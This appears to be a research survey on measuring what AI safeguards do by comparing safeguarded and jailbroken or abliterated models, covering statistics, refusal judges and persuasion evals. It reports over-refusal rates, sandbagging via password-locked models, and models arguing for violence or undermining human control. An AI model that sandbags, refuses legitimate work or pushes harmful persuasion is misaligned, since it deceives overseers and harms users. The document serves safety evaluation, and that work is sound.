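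Using harmless tasks to estimate how much a jailbreak damages the model's abilities assumes that the damage is the same on harmful tasks. Jailbreaks seem to impair long, multi-step work more than recall, so the harmless tasks should resemble the harmful ones in subject, length and difficulty. If the safeguarded version wrongly refuses some harmless tasks, jailbreaking it will also raise its score on them, and subtracting that rise from the change on harmful tasks will discard a real effect of safety training.

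In multiple-choice tests, Dombrowski and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the model's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the first token of its response. This gives them an answer even when the model would have refused. For open-ended tasks, they use another language model to grade the quality of answers to harmless prompts.

The choice of scale can also affect the result. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both ten points, but the second halves the score. In a study of successive model releases, Young made a similar adjustment in both percentage points and log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The direction of the effect differed between the two scales in 3 of 21 cases. It seems best to choose the scale in advance and publish the unadjusted scores too.

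### Checking that the removal worked

If an attempt to remove safeguards fails, the two versions will behave similarly even if the safeguards have a large effect. After one of Young's edits, Google's Gemma 4 refused 90.1% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 89.3% before. Young found this by testing on prompts that weren't used to make the edit. Reusing the same prompts for testing could make a removal method look more successful than it is.

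A model that complies may still not be showing its full ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test methods for drawing out hidden ability. Researchers train a model to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Since they know how well the model does with the password, they can measure how much of that ability a method recovers without it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover all of it. But this may not work when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than any human.

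Fine-tuning is still the most widely used approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing the internal activity of eleven password-locked models worked as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Success on password-locked models is therefore encouraging but not conclusive, while a method that fails on them is probably too weak to show what a model can do.

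Using more than one removal method also helps, because different methods tend to have different side effects. Kabir and Tiganj applied their three methods to the same original model, so differences among the resulting versions must come from how they were made. If versions made by two quite different methods gain about equally on harmful tasks, the gain is unlikely to be a side effect of one method. If the gains differ, the researcher should report both results, since an average would not describe either version.

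Reporting only the best of several methods makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could obtain. But the highest score is likely to be partly luck, so the winning version needs a second test on new prompts. Comparing many versions also produces false alarms. One safeguarded version and four jailbroken ones make ten pairs, so even if none of them really differed, a 5% significance threshold would flag an average of 0.5 pairs as different. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends comparing models question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

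### The trouble with a harmless placebo

Training a model to comply with harmful requests exposes it to harmful examples, but it also gives the model more training. A third version, given the same amount of training on harmless data, can serve as a control. If it changes as much as the jailbroken version, the harmful examples didn't cause the change.

The placebo, harmless fine-tuning, can weaken safeguards too. When Fraser and colleagues trained their two models on two collections of everyday instructions and answers, without any safety-related questions, compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. Dombrowski and colleagues include harmless fine-tuning in their toolkit as a way to remove safeguards. Subtracting the placebo's effect would therefore subtract some of the safeguard removal that the researcher wanted to measure.

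Training the model on its own answers may be a better placebo. When Fraser and colleagues trained the small Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, its safeguards weakened far less. They conclude that most of the damage comes from the new content or format of the data rather than from training itself. But they tried this on only one model, which has a billion parameters. This placebo also contains too little new material to measure the damage that new material does.

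Abliteration needs a different placebo because it involves no training. The researcher can suppress a random direction of the same size, as the introspection study described earlier did. If that lowers the model's maths scores as much as suppressing the refusal direction does, the loss has little to do with refusal.

### Repeating the removal

Removing a model's safeguards twice with the same method can produce noticeably different models. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of harmful requests and the model from another complied with 82%.

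Abliteration results can also vary between runs, because the tools search partly at random for the best edit. Young repeated ten edits with a second seed and estimated that residual refusal has a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points between runs. For the difference between two separately edited models, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 13 points. Two methods that work equally well on average could therefore easily differ by ten points in a single trial. The 9.2-point estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1, and it comes from two small models.

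Estimating how another attempt to jailbreak a model would turn out requires testing several independently made jailbroken versions and reporting results for each. Testing one version on more prompts only measures that version more precisely. Someone who wants to know about one particular model that is already available for download can test that model alone, because it will not change between tests.

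### When people take part

People differ from one another much more than copies of a model do. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a catastrophic scenario, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. If different experts had tested the safeguarded and jailbroken versions, the choice of experts could have determined the result.

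Random assignment prevents researchers or participants from choosing who gets which version. It also makes the two groups similar on average when there are many participants, but it can't do this reliably with three. In persuasion studies, each person should usually talk to only one version, because beliefs changed by the first conversation would carry over into the second.

Researchers also have to keep everyone in the analysis, including people whose model refused to help. If the safeguarded version refuses half its participants and the researcher drops them, the remaining participants may have asked for milder things or worded their requests more cleverly, so they are no longer comparable with the people who used the jailbroken version. Analysing everyone by the version they were assigned avoids this problem and counts refusals as part of the safeguards' effect.

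### Ceiling effects

If the safeguarded version already complies with everything, removing its safeguards can't make it comply more. In Young's study, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the harmful prompts before any editing, so its refusal rate could fall by up to 89.9 percentage points. An older Mistral model refused only 55.7%, which left less room for a drop. Grok 4 nearly always argued for conspiracy theories when told to, so removing its safeguards could change even less on that task. Finding no difference there would mean that its safeguards were doing little on that task, but it wouldn't show whether they work against other requests, such as those about weapons.

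Capability tests can also have a ceiling. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on a test involving one influence campaign. Anthropic considers this test saturated, so it no longer distinguishes well between very capable models and more capable ones.

Keeping only prompts that the safeguarded version has refused can address the compliance ceiling, but it can also exaggerate the effect of removing the safeguards. If the safeguarded version's responses vary from run to run, some of those refusals happened by chance, and it would refuse fewer of the same prompts in a second run. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one run to choose the prompts and a fresh run of both versions to measure refusals.

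### A worked example with 200 prompts

Suppose a researcher gives the same 200 harmful prompts to both versions of a model and gets these invented results:

| | Jailbroken version refuses | Jailbroken version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguarded version refuses** | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| **Safeguarded version answers** | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| **Total** | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The safeguarded version refuses 170 of the 200 prompts (85%) and the jailbroken version refuses 22 (11%), a drop of 74 percentage points. Of the 170 prompts the safeguarded version refuses, the jailbroken version still refuses 20 (about 12%).

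McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is a standard way to check whether chance could explain such a difference. It uses only the 152 prompts on which the versions behave differently. The other 48 give no reason to think that either version refuses more often. If removal had no overall effect on refusal, each of the 152 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 76 would fall on each side. The actual split is 150 to 2. With *b* and *c* standing for these two numbers, the test statistic is:

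**(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (150 − 2)² ÷ 152 ≈ 144**

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a credible explanation. The formula becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements, so Kübler and colleagues recommend calculating the coin-toss probability exactly in that case.

A large test statistic doesn't always mean a large effect. If the versions had agreed on 4,800 prompts instead of 48, the statistic would still be 144, but refusals would have fallen by only 3 percentage points. The researcher should also report the size of the difference with a margin of error. With the original 48, the 95% interval runs from about 68 to 80 points. This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for how results might differ if the safeguards were removed a second time.

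Comparing the versions prompt by prompt hardly narrows the interval in this example, because nearly all the disagreements go the same way. It helps more when the two versions perform similarly, as they often do on harmless control tasks. Kübler and colleagues consider two models that each get about half the questions right and disagree on 10% of them. Treating their results as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so a researcher could miss real damage from the removal method.

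The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten different requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that treat related questions as a cluster.

### When there seems to be no difference

Researchers often want to show that removing a model's safeguards has left its general ability intact. Suppose both versions answer 200 harmless questions. On 12 questions, only the safeguarded version is right, on 8 only the jailbroken version is right, and on the other 180 both are right or both are wrong. The jailbroken version's score is 2 percentage points lower, and McNemar's test gives 4² ÷ 20 = 0.8, which is far from statistically significant.

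The two versions may still differ in ability even though the test found no significant difference. The 90% interval for the change runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 6, so the data are compatible with no damage and with damage that might matter. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so if we treated "not significant" as "equal", we would find equality most often in the weakest studies.

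To support a claim of equality, the researcher has to set an equivalence bound in advance, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the bound and the other to rule out a gain larger than the bound. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the bound in both directions. With a bound of 5 points in either direction, the invented result fails because a loss of almost 6 points remains plausible.

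Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed. If two versions disagree on 10% of questions but are truly equal in accuracy, a test needs about 250 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 5 percentage points, and about 1,550 to show it within 2. The number depends on how often the versions disagree, so harder questions don't necessarily require a larger test.

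Two models can also have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Singh examined published results for compressed language models, whose makers similarly want to show that compression did no harm. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none used a numerical bound set in advance. Claims that abliteration leaves a model's abilities intact should be checked in the same way.

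A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence bound of 10 points. Four models did significantly better in one language than in the other on McNemar's test, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, so the study still counted the scores in the two languages as equivalent.

The width of the bound should depend on the conclusion it has to support. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a bound of 5 points to compare eight models with similar scores, because another group of models differed from them by 30 to 48 points, and repeated the analysis with bounds of 3 and 7. The same reasoning could apply to safeguarded and jailbroken versions of a model. An undetected 5-point loss of general ability would make little difference to how we interpret a 74-point change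 on harmful tasks, but it could account for most of a 6-point change.

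## Measuring refusal, compliance and harm

A comparison of refusal rates is only as reliable as the labels on the responses. Labelling thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on an automatic judge, which may be a list of phrases, a classifier or another language model. Different judges measure different things. A judge can also make more mistakes on one version of a model than on the other, which can create an apparent difference where none exists.

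### From refusal phrases to real help

The simplest way to measure refusal is to search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it only measures wording. A better method is to have a judge read the whole response and decide whether the model declined. Harm needs a separate measure, because a model can comply with a harmful request and still produce nothing dangerous. A response is correct if its content is true and would work. It is useful if it would bring a particular person closer to causing harm than they could get without the model, for example with a search engine.

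Suppose a bakery trains a model to keep its lemon cake recipe secret and counts any disclosure as harm. When someone asks for the recipe, the model says it can't normally share it, then gives the whole recipe, including the secret pinch of cardamom, but with a baking time of three hours instead of forty minutes.

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Refused | The response contains "can't" |
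| Judged refusal | Not refused | A full recipe follows the disclaimer |
| Judged harmfulness | Harmful | The secret ingredient is out |
| Correctness | Wrong | The cake would burn |
| Usefulness | Depends on the reader | A rival baker would spot the wrong time and learn the secret, while a beginner would ruin the cake |

So the same response could count as evidence that the safeguard worked or that it failed. Most studies judge how harmful a response is but don't check whether it is correct. Correctness is easier to check on harmless tasks used as substitutes, like those Nikolić and colleagues used to measure the jailbreak tax.

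### Three widely used judges

StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, uses a language model to decide whether a response is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

**score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2**

A refusal scores zero. A response rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The score doesn't directly measure correctness, so a confidently stated error can get the maximum score.

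To validate the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models, including one whose makers had trained away its safeguards. On a 0-to-1 scale, StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while those from phrase matching were 0.48 higher. Phrase matching also tended to rank the less effective jailbreaks higher. StrongREJECT's typical error was 0.08 over all responses but 0.20 on those that people considered at least partly harmful.

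The HarmBench set of harmful requests comes with its own classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B that gives a yes-or-no verdict. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. They chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its ability. The classifier therefore measures willingness, like the judge Kowal and colleagues use for persuasion attempts. The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set. Mazeika and colleagues also tested it on difficult cases, such as responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that many earlier classifiers handled these badly.

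The WildGuard judge separately classifies whether a request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the response is harmful. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had three people label 1,725 responses and compared the judge's labels with the majority label. WildGuard's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was 88.6 for detecting refusals but only 75.4 for detecting harmful responses.

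### How well judges agree with people

The percentage of labels on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, labelled 7,040 responses by hand, and about 70% of them were refusals. A judge that labelled every response a refusal would therefore agree with them 70% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a judge achieves:

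**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse is negative. Xie and colleagues tested a range of judges on 4,400 of their labelled responses:

| Judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.37 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 |
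| Language models fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 to 0.84 |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because Xie and colleagues trained them on the other 2,640 labels, which came from the same people and covered the same requests. HarmBench's classifier and WildGuard also follow somewhat different definitions from SORRY-Bench, which counts a response as compliance only if it gives substantial help, so nonsense counts as refusal. Some of the lower scores are probably due to these different definitions rather than to worse judging.

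A newer comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), tested six judges against the same human labels. On one set of 400 responses, StrongREJECT's method agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The best judge, JADES, reached 92.3% by splitting each request into smaller questions and scoring the response on each. JADES's developers had built that set, but JADES also came first on a set from another team.

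That second set had no outright refusals, and people considered only 73 of its 330 responses successful jailbreaks. One of the weaker judges, from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, was right 85.5% of the time, but always answering "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. More than a third of the responses this judge labelled successful were not. Jailbroken versions produce many responses that neither refuse outright nor succeed as jailbreaks, so a judge's accuracy on a set full of plain refusals is weak evidence of how well it will handle them.

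People don't always agree with one another either. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts gave the same label to 93.4% of 700 responses, about as often as language-model judges agreed with either of them. The three people who labelled responses for WildGuard agreed fairly well about refusal, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.72, but only moderately about whether a response was harmful, with a kappa of 0.50, which limits how reliable any judge of harm can be.

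A judge model with its own safeguards may refuse to judge responses. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B to reason before giving its verdict, its kappa fell to −0.51, because it often reacted to the harmful request and declined to judge the response, which they counted as a disagreement. Mu used a jailbroken version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the judge to make such refusals less likely.

### Why altered models are harder to judge

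An ordinary chat model usually apologises when it refuses and doesn't when it answers, so even a crude judge can tell refusals from answers fairly well. Removing the safeguards can break this pattern. The jailbroken version may stop apologising but give an empty or invented answer, or it may keep the disclaimers and answer in full.

An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly vague or incoherent responses. A judge that only checks for refusals would count such responses as successful jailbreaks.

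Young found the opposite problem in abliterated models, where phrase matching over full responses reported more refusals than WildGuard did. Phrase matching counted disclaimers as refusals, and these often appeared late in long answers that WildGuard labelled as compliance. When phrase matching covered only the first 100 tokens, the two methods nearly matched on average but still differed by several points for many models. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that changing response length could shift success rates based on phrase matching by up to 30%.

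Young's results also show that the two methods agree much less after abliteration. The kappa between them was 0.73 for the original models, 0.39 for the versions Young edited, and 0.18 for abliterated models that other people had published. The last figure exaggerates the disagreement because WildGuard labelled only 6.4% of the published models' responses as refusals, and when one label is that rare, most of the agreement counts as chance. The methods agreed on 92% of responses from the originals, 72% from Young's versions and 79% from the published models.

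The methods disagree, and Young had no human labels to determine which one is right. An audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that WildGuard labelled many responses as compliance that people considered refusals, and rarely made the opposite mistake. If it does the same with abliterated models, it understates how often they still refuse. WildGuard's training data included responses from models without safeguards, but those models had been retrained, not abliterated.

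Researchers also have to decide how to score nonsense, which a damaged model may produce often. SORRY-Bench counts it as refusal, while Young puts it in a separate category that counts as not refused. A removal method that wrecks a model would therefore seem to have left its safeguards in place under SORRY-Bench's rule, but to have removed them under Young's. Reporting nonsense separately avoids both mistakes.

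The safeguarded version can also be hard to judge. When a safe-completion answers only part of a request, phrase matching may find no refusal, while WildGuard could classify the same answer as a refusal because its definition includes "selective refusal".

### How a judge can create a difference

Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 harmful requests to each version of a model, and each version gives a truly harmful answer to 200 of them. The safeguarded version refuses the other 800, while the jailbroken version answers its other 800 with confident but empty text. The judge correctly identifies 90% of the harmful answers from both versions, but it also mistakes 2% of the refusals and 30% of the empty text for harmful answers.

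| | Safeguarded version | Jailbroken version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 180 | 180 |
| Other responses | 800 | 800 |
| Other responses the judge calls harmful | 16 | 240 |
| **Reported rate of harmful answers** | **19.6%** | **42.0%** |

Errors by the judge could lead a researcher to report that removing the safeguards raised the rate of harmful answers by 22 percentage points when the rate had not changed. A larger test would only make the false result look more certain. A judge that counts answers with late disclaimers as refusals could instead hide a real increase.

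When the judge's error rates are known, the researcher can correct for them. If *m* is the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and *f* the share of other responses that it wrongly calls harmful, then:

**true rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)**

For the jailbroken version, this gives (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.20. The same calculation with *f* = 0.02 also gives 0.20 for the safeguarded version. The correction requires a separate error rate for each version, so people have to label a random sample of responses from each, preferably without knowing which version produced them.

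The samples also have to be fairly large. If people check 100 harmless responses from the jailbroken version and find that the judge wrongly labeled 30 of them harmful, the 95% interval for *f* runs from about 21% to 39%. The corrected rate of harmful answers could then be from 6% to 30%, even if everything else is known exactly.

If a judge has the same error rates for both versions, its errors don't create a false difference, but they shrink a real one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automatic judges against human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The combination agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of attempts, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. With those error rates, the measured difference would be 1 − 0.236 − 0.023 = 74% of the true one, so a real gap of 50 points would be measured as 37 points.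 The researchers chose much of the sample to balance apparent successes and failures, so the error rates could differ in ordinary use.

### Choosing the requests

A poor set of requests makes the results unreliable even if the judge is perfect. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests written by a language model, includes 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, according to Souly and colleagues. Those 24 mostly measure one behaviour. Other sets include unanswerable questions, such as one that requests a diagnosis without listing the symptoms, or questions that models readily answer because the activity is legal in many places. Removing the safeguards can't change the responses to either kind of question much.

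The mix of topics also affects the overall rate. Xie and colleagues examined ten earlier sets of requests and found about three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. Their own set has ten requests for each of 44 topics, so that common topics don't dominate. But equal weighting gives unqualified legal advice, which most models provide, as much influence on the rate as violent crime.

The wording of a request also affects compliance. Adding technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested. Encoding requests usually lowered it, by as much as 68 points, mostly because the models couldn't decode them and wrote nonsense. SORRY-Bench counts nonsense as refusal, so this inability makes the models look safer on encoded requests than on plain ones.

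Even a perfect answer to some requests would give little help. One of HarmBench's developers spent ten minutes per request searching Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found answers to half. Using the same method, the developer found no answers to 20 HarmBench requests that came with specific background information. The test was small, but it suggests that compliance on an older set like AdvBench can greatly overstate how much help a jailbroken model gives beyond what a search engine provides.

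A set that covers everyday crime may also show little about how a model responds to questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore made a narrower set of 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A language model wrote the questions and a classifier removed the ones it labelled safe, so some may still be vague or unanswerable, as Souly and colleagues found with other machine-written sets. The set leaves out answers to avoid spreading dangerous information, so it can only show whether a model refuses or complies.

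To measure knowledge, Dombrowski and colleagues use WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The questions cover knowledge related to dangerous work, but models rarely refuse them because they are harmless in themselves. The researchers combine willingness and knowledge into a single estimate of how much dangerous help a user could get from the model. This estimate assumes that a model that can answer the harmless questions would also do well on the dangerous ones.

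The choice of domain can reverse a conclusion. Young compared an older and a newer Gemma model after several kinds of abliteration. The newer model kept more of its refusals on the full set of requests, but only because of the requests for malicious code. On the public sets of general harmful requests, it kept fewer than the older model.

### Refusing legitimate requests

A model can also refuse requests that it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. The Swiss court's models, for example, sometimes declined to process criminal rulings. Harmfulness judges can't detect over-refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless. Measuring over-refusal requires a set of legitimate requests and a judge that checks for refusal.

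Rao and colleagues tested judges on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless questions with alarming words in them. WildGuard achieved an F1 score of 92.8 for detecting refusals, and phrase matching scored 71.0. The best harmfulness classifier scored 64.1 when Rao and colleagues counted every response it labelled harmless as a refusal.

Over-refusal may be harder to judge than harmful compliance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers checked two automatic judges on deliberately difficult cases. The researchers agreed with the judge that detects unsafe answers 91% of the time, and with the judge that detects refusals of harmless requests 79% of the time. Each check covered at most about a hundred responses.

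A small over-refusal rate can affect many people, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It would block 9 harmful requests and about 200 legitimate ones. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests are about weapons and the legitimate users can easily rephrase, but may not be if the harm is minor.

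Comparing the two versions on legitimate requests shows how many refusals of those requests come from safety training. In Young's study, abliteration significantly reduced refusals of 350 harmless prompts in 41 of 42 edited models, and the exception was a model whose edit had also failed to reduce refusals of harmful prompts. The safeguards in these models had therefore caused refusals of some legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which a test with only harmful requests would have missed.

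## Persuasion attempts in simulated conversations

Researchers can't ethically test whether a model could talk real people into violence. A language model can play the listener instead, but it may not respond to persuasion as a person would. Kowal and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. They also argue that a failed attempt matters because the same argument might work on someone else. Models can easily produce such arguments for thousands of people, and on the most serious subjects, convincing a few would be enough to do great harm.

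The drawback of counting persuasion attempts is that a clumsy argument scores the same as a brilliant one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately tests whether participants' beliefs or behaviour change.

### How the Attempt to Persuade Eval works

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, by Kowal and colleagues, has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. The plainly harmful statements cover physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture.

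GPT-4o plays a listener who rates their belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100, and it opens the conversation by explaining that view. The model being tested, instructed to persuade the listener as effectively as it can, then replies. They continue for three rounds. A second copy of GPT-4o judges whether each reply tries to move the listener towards the statement, and GPT-4o-mini checks for refusals using StrongREJECT's method. A reply that neither refuses nor tries to persuade counts as a non-attempt. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave many of these, including one that argued for studying a crime to prevent it.

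The main results use only the first reply, where persuasion attempts are most common. In longer conversations, models tend to drift off the subject or start agreeing with the listener.

To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of replies chosen to include plenty of non-attempts. The sample left out outright refusals because they are easy to label. The judge agreed with the researchers' majority label 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. On the plainly harmful statements, agreement was 77% and kappa was 0.55. The judge could not reliably rate how strongly a model was trying to persuade. When models were told to persuade at a particular strength from 0 to 100, the judge identified the right strength 2% of the time, little better than guessing.

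GPT-4o was sometimes the tested model, the listener and the judge at once, so Kowal and colleagues also tried other models as listener and judge. Five judge models scored the same conversations about plainly harmful statements and put GPT-4o's attempt rate between 56% and 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the listener, the range was 57% to 74%. Changing the listener also lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate from 28% to 19%, even though the listener had written only one message by the time GPT-4o refused.

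In March 2026, a separate implementation of *APE* in Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, approximately reproduced the original first-reply results for three safeguarded models. On the plainly harmful statements, GPT-4.1 attempted persuasion 10% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 3% of the time, and o4-mini never did.

### GPT-4o before and after jailbreaking

Kowal and colleagues then compared safeguarded GPT-4o with the version they had jailbroken through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the percentage of replies that attempted persuasion and the percentage that refused.

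| Harmful category | Attempts, safeguarded | Attempts, jailbroken | Refusals, safeguarded | Refusals, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Human trafficking | 67 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| Mass murder | 48 | 93 | 38 | 2 |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54 | 99 | 39 | 0 |
| Torture | 91 | 100 | 9 | 0 |

Jailbreaking raised the average rate of persuasion attempts across the five categories from 69% to 98% and lowered the average refusal rate from 27% to under 1%. It made almost no difference on harmless topics, where the safeguarded version already argued for nearly every statement.

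The fall in refusals is more certain than the rise in persuasion attempts. Refusals are easy to recognise, whereas on harmful topics the judge's labels for attempts differed from people's fairly often. The comparison with human labels also used replies from safeguarded GPT-4o and a small Llama model, so it's unclear how accurate the judge is on the jailbroken version.

The two versions also had different system prompts. The fine-tuning had taught GPT-4o to respond to a particular jailbreak text, and the researchers added a short form of that text to the jailbroken version's system prompt. The results therefore show the combined effect of the fine-tuning and the text.

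The choice of statements may also have pushed the jailbroken version's attempt rate towards 100%. Kowal and colleagues used that version to write the plainly harmful statements, because many other models would have refused to write at least some of them. The set therefore contains nothing that the jailbroken version refused to write about.

Safeguarded GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful statements also varied between experiments, from 59% to an average of 69% in this comparison. The rise to 98% is much larger than that variation. Differences of about ten points between categories are less reliable, particularly because each category has only 20 statements.

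### Refusing to help but agreeing to persuade

In another experiment, Kowal and colleagues turned the 100 harmful statements into requests for help with the same acts. Safeguarded GPT-4o refused all 100 requests, but when told to persuade someone to commit the acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited much of this content, so GPT-4o's behaviour probably wasn't a deliberate exception for persuasion. More likely, its safety training had covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to promote one. Whether OpenAI's o3 refused similarly depended on how a question was worded.

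The requests differed in other ways, though. In the persuasion test, the harmful goal was in the system prompt and the user objected to it, whereas in the test of direct help, the user asked for something harmful. GPT-4o may simply have been more likely to follow harmful instructions when they were in the system prompt. Putting the requests for direct help in the system prompt too would test this explanation.

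Either way, the choice of requests could greatly change an estimate of what GPT-4o's safeguards do. Jailbreaking could raise its compliance with the direct requests by up to 100 percentage points, but its persuasion attempts by at most 41.

### Newer models

Developers can train models to refuse harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful statements. They also declined to argue for 15 to 20% of the statements about conspiracies and undermining human control, while earlier models had almost never declined statements of this kind.

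Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much worse, attempting persuasion on about 90% of the plainly harmful statements at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted it on 35%, and its results had varied widely between releases. After the researchers reported the problem to Google, a later release of 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often in two of the harmful categories, but the improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro.

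Changing Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning setting had about twice the effect that jailbreaking had on GPT-4o, so researchers comparing two versions of a model also need to use the same reasoning setting for both. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting.

Kowal and colleagues did not jailbreak these newer models. Jailbreaking GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 could raise attempts by nearly 100 points, compared with about 10 for Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning. So the GPT-4o comparison is a poor guide to how much jailbreaking would change a newer model.

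### Developers' before-and-after tests

Developers can use a helpful-only model for the same kind of comparison. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports persuasion tests on the helpful-only and released versions of o1.

In one test, MakeMePay, o1 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. In 1,000 conversations with each version, the released o1 got a payment 27% of the time and the helpful-only version 24%, a difference that chance could explain. The released version collected slightly less of the available money, 4% compared with 5%. Safety training had clearly reduced both measures for two related models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

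OpenAI also asked people which of two political social media messages they found more persuasive. The helpful-only o1's messages beat GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. The released o1 refused to write them, so it had no quality score. In a third test, MakeMeSay, the model had to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword. OpenAI noted that playing such a game didn't break its rules, so a safety-trained model had little reason to refuse. Safety training could therefore appear to block persuasion completely or barely affect it, depending on the task. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, also included a helpful-only version and reported a medium persuasion risk for it.

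Anthropic tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign. In the version it introduced with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, an agent works on several social media platforms for several simulated weeks and must obtain accounts and cope with bans. The two scenarios involve discouraging people from voting and inflaming social divisions. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three sizes and reports the median score, out of 32, for the largest size.

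| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
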